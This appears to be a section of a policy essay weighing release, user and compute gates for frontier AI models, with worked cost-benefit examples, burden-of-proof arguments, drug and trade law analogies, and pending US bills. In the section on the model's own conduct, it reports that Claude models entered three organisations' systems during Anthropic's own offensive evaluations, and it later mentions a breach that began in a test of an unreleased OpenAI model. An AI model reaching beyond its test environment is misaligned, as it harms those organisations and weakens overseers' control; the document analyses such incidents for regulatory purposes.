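A release gate that keeps a whole *hosted* model from the public for longer than a short test mostly fails the necessity step, because blocking, monitoring and a brief staged release give most of the protection. Blocks can be narrow. For example, SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 may search source code for flaws but is still blocked from scanning compiled programs, penetration testing and writing exploits, and that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5.

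Most of these milder measures are unavailable once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it no longer controls the copies. A release gate is therefore easiest to defend where the model would give real help with a pathogen and no equivalent weights are already public. If equivalent weights are public, the gate fails the suitability test, which comes before necessity.

A user gate on a whole general-purpose model fails because the developer can separate the model's functions, as Fable and Mythos illustrate. A gate on writing exploits or on professional virology is much easier to justify. Anthropic's refusal to consider any individual for Red Team Access is a separate restriction, and justifying it would require showing that case-by-case review could not work.

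A compute gate does worst of the three, because all six measures act later and more precisely, when there is a model to test and a user to identify. The gate remains necessary only against dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or misbehaviour by the model during development.

### Weighing refusals against attacks

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. It stops 90 attackers and admits 10. It also refuses 49,995 of the 999,900 honest applicants, or about 555 for every attacker it stops. Fewer than one refused applicant in 500 is malicious, even though the check is right about 95% of the time. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful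 refusals.

Whether that is acceptable depends on two further quantities. Let *H* be the extra harm that one malicious applicant would do if admitted, on average, and *c* the cost of a refusal to one honest applicant. Compared with open access, the check is worth having if

90*H* > 49,995*c*, or *H* > 555*c* approximately.

If a wrongful refusal costs someone $1,000 in lost work, the check pays for itself when the average attacker would do more than about $556,000 of extra harm. A user gate would fail this test for petty website defacement and pass it for ransomware against hospitals. Changes to the check move the threshold a great deal:

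| Version of the check | Attackers stopped | Honest people refused for good | Refused per attacker stopped | Harm per attacker at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 49,995 | 555 | $556,000 |
| Catches 99% of attackers | 99 | 49,995 | 505 | $505,000 |
| Wrongly refuses only 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 111 | $111,000 |
| Original check with a quick appeal | 81 | about 5,000 | 62 | $117,000 |
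| Original check, for a narrower function | 90 | 2,495 | 28 | $28,000 |

Catching more attackers barely helps, since the check already catches most of them. Refusing fewer honest people helps far more, because the break-even harm falls in proportion to the number refused. With a fifth as many wrongful refusals, it falls to a fifth. The appeal in the fourth row readmits 90% of the honest people refused, at a cost of $100 each for the delay, but it also readmits nine attackers. The appeal still does nearly as well as the more accurate check, and it may be easier to build.

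The last row assumes that only 50,000 people need the restricted function and that all 100 attackers are among them. Everyone else keeps using the ordinary model without applying. This row represents the identity check required only for dangerous functions, which lowers the break-even harm by a factor of 20 without any improvement in accuracy.

*H* counts only harm that the gate prevents. If nine in ten malicious applicants could do the same damage with an open-weight model, the average falls to a tenth, so $2 million of damage per attacker counts as only $200,000. A check that was worthwhile in April can stop being worthwhile by November because other models have caught up. Giving victims' losses more weight, on the grounds that they never agreed to the risk, makes a check easier to justify. Counting those losses double halves every figure in the last column.

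Putting refusals and attacks into dollars shows which facts a gatekeeper would have to produce, though it does not answer Scalia's objection that a judge has no common scale for them. Anthropic and OpenAI could supply their refusal rates, but nobody knows how many malicious people apply, because those who succeed do not reveal their intentions.

#### Compared with what?

The comparison so far has been with open access, but without vetting, Anthropic would presumably keep blocking exploit writing for everybody, as it does for ordinary users of Fable 5. Compared with that block, the user gate widens access. In the example, the check admits 949,905 honest people who would otherwise be blocked, along with 10 attackers.

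With the same cost of $1,000 per refused person, each of the three policies is best over some range:

| Average extra harm per malicious applicant admitted | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about $556,000 | Open access |
| From $556,000 to about $95 million | Vetting |
| Above $95 million | Blocking the function for everyone |

Above the upper limit, the 10 attackers who slip through would do more harm than the 949,905 honest users gain. A cyber capability could fall in the middle range for years. The expected harm from help with a pathogen might exceed the upper limit of $95 million per malicious applicant even if only one in a thousand succeeded, because an outbreak could cost trillions. But a refused vaccine researcher loses more than a refused programmer. If each refusal cost $100,000, the middle range would run from about $56 million to $9.5 billion, and vetting biologists might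 be better than blocking them all.

#### Release and compute gates

A release gate delays users instead of refusing some of them. By Merali's estimate, someone who uses the model full time would lose about 16 minutes a week during a 30-day hold, or a little over an hour in total. At $40 an hour, a million such users would lose about $46 million. A single serious attack can cost that much, so a short hold for testing could easily pass. A six-month hold costs far more than six times as much, because users fall further behind each month.

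A compute gate prevents some models from being trained and some companies from being founded, and no one can count how many. The gate's benefits are just as speculative, since the examiner has no model to test. A judge who put the burden of proof on the government would probably rule against it for that reason alone.

### When the danger is the model's own conduct

The analysis so far has assumed that dangerous users misuse an obedient model. The 2026 incidents included a different danger: Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during evaluations that Anthropic itself was running. Anthropic identified the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and said that none had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany a public release.

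A user gate could not have prevented this, since Anthropic's own staff would pass any vetting. If a model is equally dangerous whoever uses it, refusing 5% of applicants, as in the example above, removes 5% of the danger and 5% of the benefit, the same result as refusing 5% at random. Vetting would help only if it selected organisations that supervise the model better.

A release gate would also have come too late to prevent the incidents, which happened before or apart from any public release, during tests of offensive ability. A regulator would demand the same kind of tests before approving a release, so a release gate could cause more such incidents unless it also required developers to isolate their tests properly.

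A compute gate has an advantage here, because it can attach conditions to a model before anyone trains or tests it. But a milder law could require every developer to isolate and monitor dangerous tests, and to report incidents, without making anyone wait for a permit. Anthropic thinks that its usual safeguards would have added a missing layer of defence, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. But it can't leave the classifiers on during these tests, because they would block the tasks it is trying to measure, so it would have to rely on isolation and live monitoring. If those failed repeatedly, the case for requiring a permit first would become much stronger.

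| | Compute gate | Release gate | User gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Weak, because computing power is poor evidence of cyber or biological skill and defenders gain no new tool | Good for weights without a public equivalent; brief for hosted models | Good while rivals lag, if defenders have staff to use the time |
| Necessity | Mostly fails, since milder measures act later and more precisely | Passes for dangerous weights; fails for long holds on hosted models | Passes for narrow functions that depend on who is asking; fails for whole models |
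| Balance | Hardest to assess, since nobody can count the models never built | Favourable for a short hold; worse as the hold lengthens | Depends on wrongful refusals, appeals and how many people must apply |
| Strongest use | Conditions on development before a model exists | Keeping weights that could help with a pathogen from publication | Opening exploit tools or professional biology to people who would otherwise face a block |
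| If the danger is the model's own conduct | Stronger, though a duty to isolate and monitor tests is milder | Too late for incidents in testing; still useful against risks after release | Fails, except by choosing users who supervise the model well |

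## Who should have to justify the restriction

Vetting users is justified only if the attackers it turns away would have done enough harm, and nobody knows how much they would have done. A researcher who is refused access can demand that Anthropic either estimate that harm or let her in, and Anthropic can demand that she show the harm is small. If neither can do so, the side with the burden of justification, meaning the duty to make the case, loses.

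Arguments about the burden of justification often mix up who must produce evidence, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens if nobody decides. American drug law shows that these can change separately. A 1938 law required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was insufficient and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell still had no approval in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

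Congress rewrote the drug law in 1962. Manufacturers still had to produce the evidence, but they now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. A drug also no longer gained approval automatically if the FDA failed to act in time. As a result, review delays that would once have let a bad drug onto the market now keep a good drug off it.

### When a one per cent chance is enough

How strong the evidence must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 99 times as much as holding back a safe one. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of 99*p*, and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Holding is cheaper when

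99*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1%.

The civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", suits disputes in which a mistake is about equally bad either way. Criminal courts require stronger proof because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times worse, the same reasoning gives a threshold of about 91%. With AI models, releasing a dangerous one is worse than withholding a safe one, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify withholding a model.

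If exactly 1% of models like this one are dangerous, releasing the model and holding it back lead to the same average loss, so the choice depends on the default rule. The public bears the risk if developers may release unless a regulator objects, while developers and their customers bear the losses from delay if release requires approval.

A test can break the tie between holding and releasing a model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 such models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. It would then fail 90 dangerous models and 495 safe ones, so a model that fails has about a 15% chance of being dangerous (90 in 585). A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance (10 in 9,415). The regulator should hold models that fail and release models that pass, whatever the default.

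About 85% of the models that fail are safe, so a company could truthfully tell a judge that its failed model was probably harmless. If the government had to prove that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous, the company would win, even though the expected loss from releasing the model is 18 times the expected loss from holding it back.

The result of the test matters less when people start out nearly sure either way:

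| Chance of danger before the test | After a fail | After a pass | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.001% | Release either way |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | Hold only after a fail |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | Hold only after a fail |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | Hold either way |

This test can change the decision only if the starting estimate lies between about 0.06% and 8.8%. A developer with a starting estimate of 10% would need a better test or a second, independent one.

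Nobody has reliable estimates of these numbers for a frontier model, and the ratio of 99 to 1 is open to dispute. Someone who thinks delay destroys many useful applications might put it at 4 to 1, which would raise the threshold to 20% and mean the regulator should release even the model that failed. Two people can therefore accept the same test result and disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much harm delay does.

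### The presumption of liberty

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), the philosopher John Stuart Mill put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, began *Harm to Others* (1984) from a similar presumption that legislators should leave people free unless they have a good reason to coerce them.

Feinberg also held that when harm is possible but not certain, a graver harm can justify restriction at a lower probability, while more valuable conduct justifies accepting more risk. The 1% threshold applies that rule with numbers. On this reading, the presumption of liberty settles ties and requires a reason for every restriction, but it does not protect a model from restriction once its chance of being dangerous has risen to 15%. A defender of default access could reply that freedom deserves extra weight. That is a fair claim about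 what is lost by holding a model back, and it belongs in the ratio, but also demanding stronger proof of danger would count freedom twice.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considered something close to a user gate when he asked how far the state may control the sale of poisons, which people buy for useful purposes as well as for murder. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make it sometimes impossible, and always expensive, for honest buyers to get what they needed. He preferred to have the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, which would make it hard for a poisoner to escape detection. OpenAI's online identity check for individuals resembles Mill's register, while Anthropic's vetting for Red Team Access is closer to the doctor's certificate.

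The register works by deterrence, which depends on the police tracing a poisoner before he has killed more than a few people. A ransomware gang in a country that doesn't extradite its citizens has less to fear from being registered, and it has probably given a false name. Punishing someone after a pandemic doesn't undo the harm. Mill's remedy therefore fits the broad middle of cyber work better than it fits work on pathogens.

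Feinberg wrote his presumption in favor of liberty for legislators, so it applies directly to a law or an export order. Anthropic can invoke it too, because a company that declines to sell a product is exercising its own liberty. A law that forced it to give every security researcher access would also need to be justified.

### What the developer knows

Supporters of licensing would require developers to justify a system before releasing it. The law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2024) that remedies after the fact have come too late for people already harmed by AI systems. They would require firms to show in advance that a high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues similarly propose that developers of high-risk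 AI present a positive case that they are keeping particular risks below limits set by a regulator. A lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

One reason for this is that developers know more than anyone else. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous without the developer's help would usually fail, even when the model was dangerous. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, relied on the same idea in November when she said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,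 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Developers' greater knowledge of their models is a good reason to make them produce evidence, but a weaker reason to make them persuade the regulator or to count delay against them. American tax officials can demand a company's accounts but still have to prove fraud themselves. Knowing the most about a model also doesn't qualify its developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Congress to have the government set binding standards and to require independent audits.

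The developer does not always know most. In June, the Commerce Department knew which weakness in Fable 5 was at issue before Anthropic did. Intelligence agencies may know which criminal groups are trying to get a capability. A biologist who is refused access knows better than the developer or the government what her lost work was worth. It makes sense to ask each of them for the evidence that only they hold.

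Safety is also hard to prove. If a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no dangerous failure, he can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million attempts takes about three million runs without a failure, and the runs must resemble what real users and attackers will do. This is why Wasil, Clymer and colleagues also want evidence about the model's internal workings, its training and the company's practices. Even so, if a regulator sets a limit that no available method can verify, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. For the same reason, requiring the government to prove danger in advance can amount to a permanent permit.

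World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on plant and animal health offer a middle course. A country that lacks sufficient evidence may restrict imports provisionally, but it must look for more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case on this point in 1999. It had required exporters to test fumigation against a moth separately on each variety of fruit, without enough evidence that the varieties differed in a way that mattered. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for that evidence or reviewed its rule in reasonable time. An AI regulator that demanded a complete new set of tests for every minor model update could face the same challenge. Differences between model versions may matter more than differences between fruit varieties, but the regulator should have to look for evidence that they do.

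Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal fits single-purpose systems better than general-purpose models. A regulator can ask whether software that ranks job applicants is accurate and appropriate for that purpose. For a general-purpose model, the answer to the same question varies among thousands of uses, most of which have nothing to do with cyberattacks or pathogens.

### Reasons owed to the people refused

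Mill's burden of proof applied to prohibitions and also to any "disparity of privilege" between one kind of person and another, which a user gate creates. The German philosopher Rainer Forst goes further in *The Right to Justification*. He argues that people may demand that the rules binding them be justified by reasons they could not reasonably reject, and that nobody may claim for himself what he denies to others.

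On Forst's view, as on Anderson's, a refused applicant is entitled to reasons, but they must also be reasons she could accept. She could accept "We cannot verify your identity", since she could apply the same rule to others and can do something to meet it. "You work alone" is harder to accept from a company that admits firms of two testers. "You are foreign" is harder still if her colleague at the next desk may use the model for the same work.

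Sellers of most products, including most AI products, do not seem to owe an explanation to people they decline to serve. The case for requiring one is stronger when few alternatives exist, or when the company is carrying out a government's wishes. English law long required innkeepers to accept travellers unless they had a good reason to refuse, partly because a traveller refused at night might have nowhere else to go. A security tester refused by both Anthropic and OpenAI is in a somewhat similar position, though open-weight models give her an alternative after a few months.

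The staff time required is a poor excuse for not giving reasons. Spending ten minutes explaining each of the roughly 50,000 refusals in the earlier vetting example would take about 8,300 hours, a year's work for four or five people. But the duty to give reasons mainly exposes refusals that have no reason behind them, which is a narrower effect than its supporters sometimes suggest. A gatekeeper can give an excellent reason and still refuse, and the duty does not decide who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

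### A cinema owner and an online casino

American law on censorship assigns all parts of the burden to the state. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state prosecuted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Under Maryland's system, a cinema owner whose film the board rejected had to go to court and prove his case, and one successful challenge had taken six months. The Court held that the censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed period and prove that the film is not constitutionally protected, and that the court must decide promptly.

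The Court had two reasons for this. A censor's job is to censor, so he may value free expression less than a judge would. And a cinema owner has little at stake in any one film, so he may show another instead of paying for a lawsuit.

That second reason came up again in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about the city's licensing of sexually oriented businesses. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three members of the Court, thought that Dallas did not have to go to court first or carry the burden of proof there. She reasoned that the city was not judging the content of anyone's speech, and that applicants had a strong incentive to sue because their whole livelihood depended on the licence.

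In AI, this distinction separates developers from users. A company that has spent $100 million on a model has the lawyers to sue and will do so if the stakes are high enough. A lone researcher is more like the cinema owner. She loses a few weeks' work, she can switch to a weaker model, and suing would cost far more than she could gain. A law that leaves the refused party to start proceedings therefore protects developers reasonably well and users hardly at all. *Freedman* binds only governments, and only where they restrict speech. It is uncertain whether much of what a model does counts as speech.

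Trade law divides the work more evenly. When Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its online casinos out of the US market, the WTO's Appellate Body described in 2005 how the burden moves:

1. The complaining country shows that the restriction breaks a trade commitment.
2. The defending country shows that the restriction appears necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting public morals.
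3. The complaining country may then name a less restrictive measure.
4. The defending country must explain why that measure is not reasonably available, or would not protect the public as well as it has chosen to.

The defending country need not rule out every conceivable alternative, since that would make the necessity test impossible to pass. But once someone names a real alternative, the country has to respond to it. Antigua proposed negotiation, which the Appellate Body rejected because its outcome was uncertain. The United States still lost part of the case, because another law appeared to let American firms take horse-racing bets remotely and the government could not show that foreign and domestic suppliers faced the same rules.

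This procedure suits AI gates well. A developer told to hold back a hosted model could name narrow blocking, monitoring or a shorter staged release, and the regulator would have to explain why these measures would be inadequate even in combination. In June, Anthropic could have named a classifier to block Amazon's technique, since it built one within 19 days. The foreign staff of approved firms could have pointed out that their American colleagues did the same work under the same supervision. The procedure is harder for individuals, who may not know what measures exist. A regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing the alternatives it had considered, so that individuals could cite them without a lawyer.

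### The bills before Congress

The proposals in circulation in early December differ most in who has to act, and in what happens if they don't.

| Proposal | Who must act to decide the matter | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The developer, by getting approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a model that seems too dangerous | A model that meets federal standards can go on sale |
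| FRONTIER Act, July text (Obernolte, Trahan) | The Commerce Secretary, by an emergency order | The model stays available, and any existing order lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The Department of Homeland Security, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown | The system keeps running |
| Gottheimer's bill | The government, within 30 days plus a possible 30 more | The developer may release the model |
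| Anthropic's draft | The government, by persuading a judge | The developer may release the model |

The MONITOR Act and Representative Jayapal's charter outline come nearest to the drug law of 1962. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it a full licensing regime in *The strongest AI bills yet* and think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

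The SAFE AI Act relies more on the government's own knowledge. It would put federal evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as public use. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, which amounts to a condition on development, like a compute gate. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not do so for 18 months. If models' task horizons keep doubling every four months, they will be about 23 times as long by then. In the meantime, developers may release models that nobody has checked against a federal standard.

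#### Forty-five days without a judge

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on who bears the burden of justification. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion in property. He can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, he must hand over the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

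Under the bill, a restriction ends unless the government acts to keep it. A provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. That order ends after 90 days unless he makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. If he never rules on the developer's request, he can't issue a final order, so the restriction ends with the provisional order.

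The government gains the advantage once the dispute leaves the department. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen. Apart from constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until there is a final one. Suing does not suspend the order, and the judge may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Secretary as bearing the burden of justifying the order, which is accurate for the hearing but less so for the court.

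If the department had used this procedure on 12 June and Anthropic had asked for a hearing the next day, the decision would have been due by 13 July and a provisional order could have lasted until 20 July. No judge would have had to look at the evidence in that time. The actual directive lasted 19 days. The bill would have given Anthropic the government's reasons, which it badly needed, but probably no court ruling. Anthropic's draft is closer to *Freedman*, since it makes the government convince a judge. That kind of procedure would need an exception for real emergencies, perhaps a few days' restriction while the judge reads the file.

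The July text does not define "adequate evidence". If a hearing officer took it to mean that danger was more likely than not, the failed model with a 15% chance of danger would go back on sale. If he took it to mean any reasonable ground for concern, nearly every order would stand. Elsewhere in the bill, verification organisations must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. That comparison would be a better test for emergency orders too, because the strength of evidence required would depend on what is at stake.

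The bill also lets only the developer ask for a hearing, not the people whom an order would exclude. An order may apply to "particular persons or categories of persons", so the Secretary could use one to bar foreign users or unvetted researchers. The Secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, but has to send provisional ones only to the developer and to congressional committees. A researcher could therefore lose access for six weeks without seeing an official reason, and could complain only to the developer, which may prefer to stay on good terms with the department.

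Trahan has since revised the bill. The November version would keep state laws that protect the public better than the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

#### Waiting for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a different kind of evidence. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, report covered incidents within 15 days and, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, preserve forensic records. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

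The bill requires reports only after something goes wrong, which answers the objection that governments restrict models because of imagined harm. But the attack on Hugging Face took a single weekend, much less than 15 days. Broadband Breakfast explains that it also would not have counted as a covered incident, because the bill excludes incidents in structured tests and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. Under the bill, the presumption of liberty holds until harm occurs in ordinary commercial use. That is the right threshold for most software, but it comes rather late for a system that could help with a pathogen.

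#### What a deadline does to a slow agency

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would limit the review of a model to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar scheme, in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could evaluate a model but not block it. It observes that such a deadline binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to meet it, because a developer can release its model if the evaluation is late.

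Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can examine two, so the backlog grows by one a month. After four months, a new submission waits two months, and from then on about one model in three reaches the 60-day limit unexamined. If the law requires approval instead, no model is released unexamined, but after a year a new submission waits six months. Hiring 50% more examiners would solve the problem under either rule.

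The default also affects how each side behaves. If a developer may release a model when the agency misses its deadline, the developer gains by answering questions slowly and submitting incomplete records, so the clock should start only once the file is complete. Frances Kelsey used that rule at the FDA to hold up Merrell's application to sell thalidomide. The rule needs a limit on how often an agency may call a file incomplete, since an obstructive reviewer could use it to block a safe model. If a missed deadline means refusal, the developer has reason to hurry but the agency has less, because a delayed model rarely causes a scandal.

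The default when a reviewer misses a deadline need not be the same for every gate. It could be to release a hosted general-purpose model, but to withhold weights that might help someone make a pathogen. For user gates, it could be to give applicants the tier below the one they asked for, as Anthropic already does for those who qualify for it.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

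### Who should pay for the test

In the worked example, releasing all 10,000 models or holding them all back would lead to the same loss of 9,900 units, where one unit is the loss from holding back a safe model. With the test, the regulator misses 10 dangerous models, a loss of 990, and holds back 495 safe ones, for a total of 1,485. The test therefore reduces the loss by 8,415 units, or about 0.84 per model. If holding back a safe model costs $50 million, testing is worth up to about $42 million per model, far more than the $5 million a year allowed for a licence in the earlier example.

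Charging the developer for testing is reasonable as long as the developer does not also choose the tester. Most of the saving goes to people who would otherwise have been victims, which might be a reason for the public to pay. But the developer chose to build the model and expects to profit from it, and the bill gives it some reason to build safer models and submit fewer bad ones.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act has large developers hire and pay the auditor who checks their compliance, though neither may have a financial interest in the other. The companies that signed the White House accord are also hiring their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they select.

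A developer's freedom to choose its tester matters even if every tester is honest. If a developer can approach three auditors, each using the same test with independent errors, and publish only the best result, a dangerous model passes at least one of them 27% of the time instead of 10%. Developers gain because almost every safe model passes too. But the total loss from mistakes rises from 1,485 to about 2,700 units, because the harm to the public from the extra dangerous releases outweighs that gain. A duty to file every result with the regulator, including failures, would remove most of the advantage.

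A better arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund, from which a public body would assign and pay the auditors. The federation's clearinghouse is meant to combine accreditation, funding and independence in this way. However, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* warns that an independent private market for checking frontier developers does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the government might do the work faster and more independently than new private firms, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine. The government would have to pay enough to hire people away from those companies.

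The same fund could compensate developers whose models the regulator wrongly held back. In the example, these developers lose 495 units, while the public avoids 8,910 units of harm from the 90 dangerous models that the test caught. Compensating the developers in full would cost less than 6% of the harm avoided, and an overcautious regulator's mistakes would show up in its own budget. It would be hard to tell which models were safe, because they were never released. A later, better test could settle some cases, as could a rival's equivalent model that had been on sale for a year without trouble.

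For user gates, the sums are smaller and the applicant should not have to pay. A refused developer expected to make money from the public, but an honest researcher who applies for exploit tools has done nothing to create the danger, and the check protects other people from dishonest applicants. A $500 fee would be trivial for a security firm but would deter a student. The company that sells the model can pay for the check out of its revenue, and if a government orders the check, the government should pay the company.
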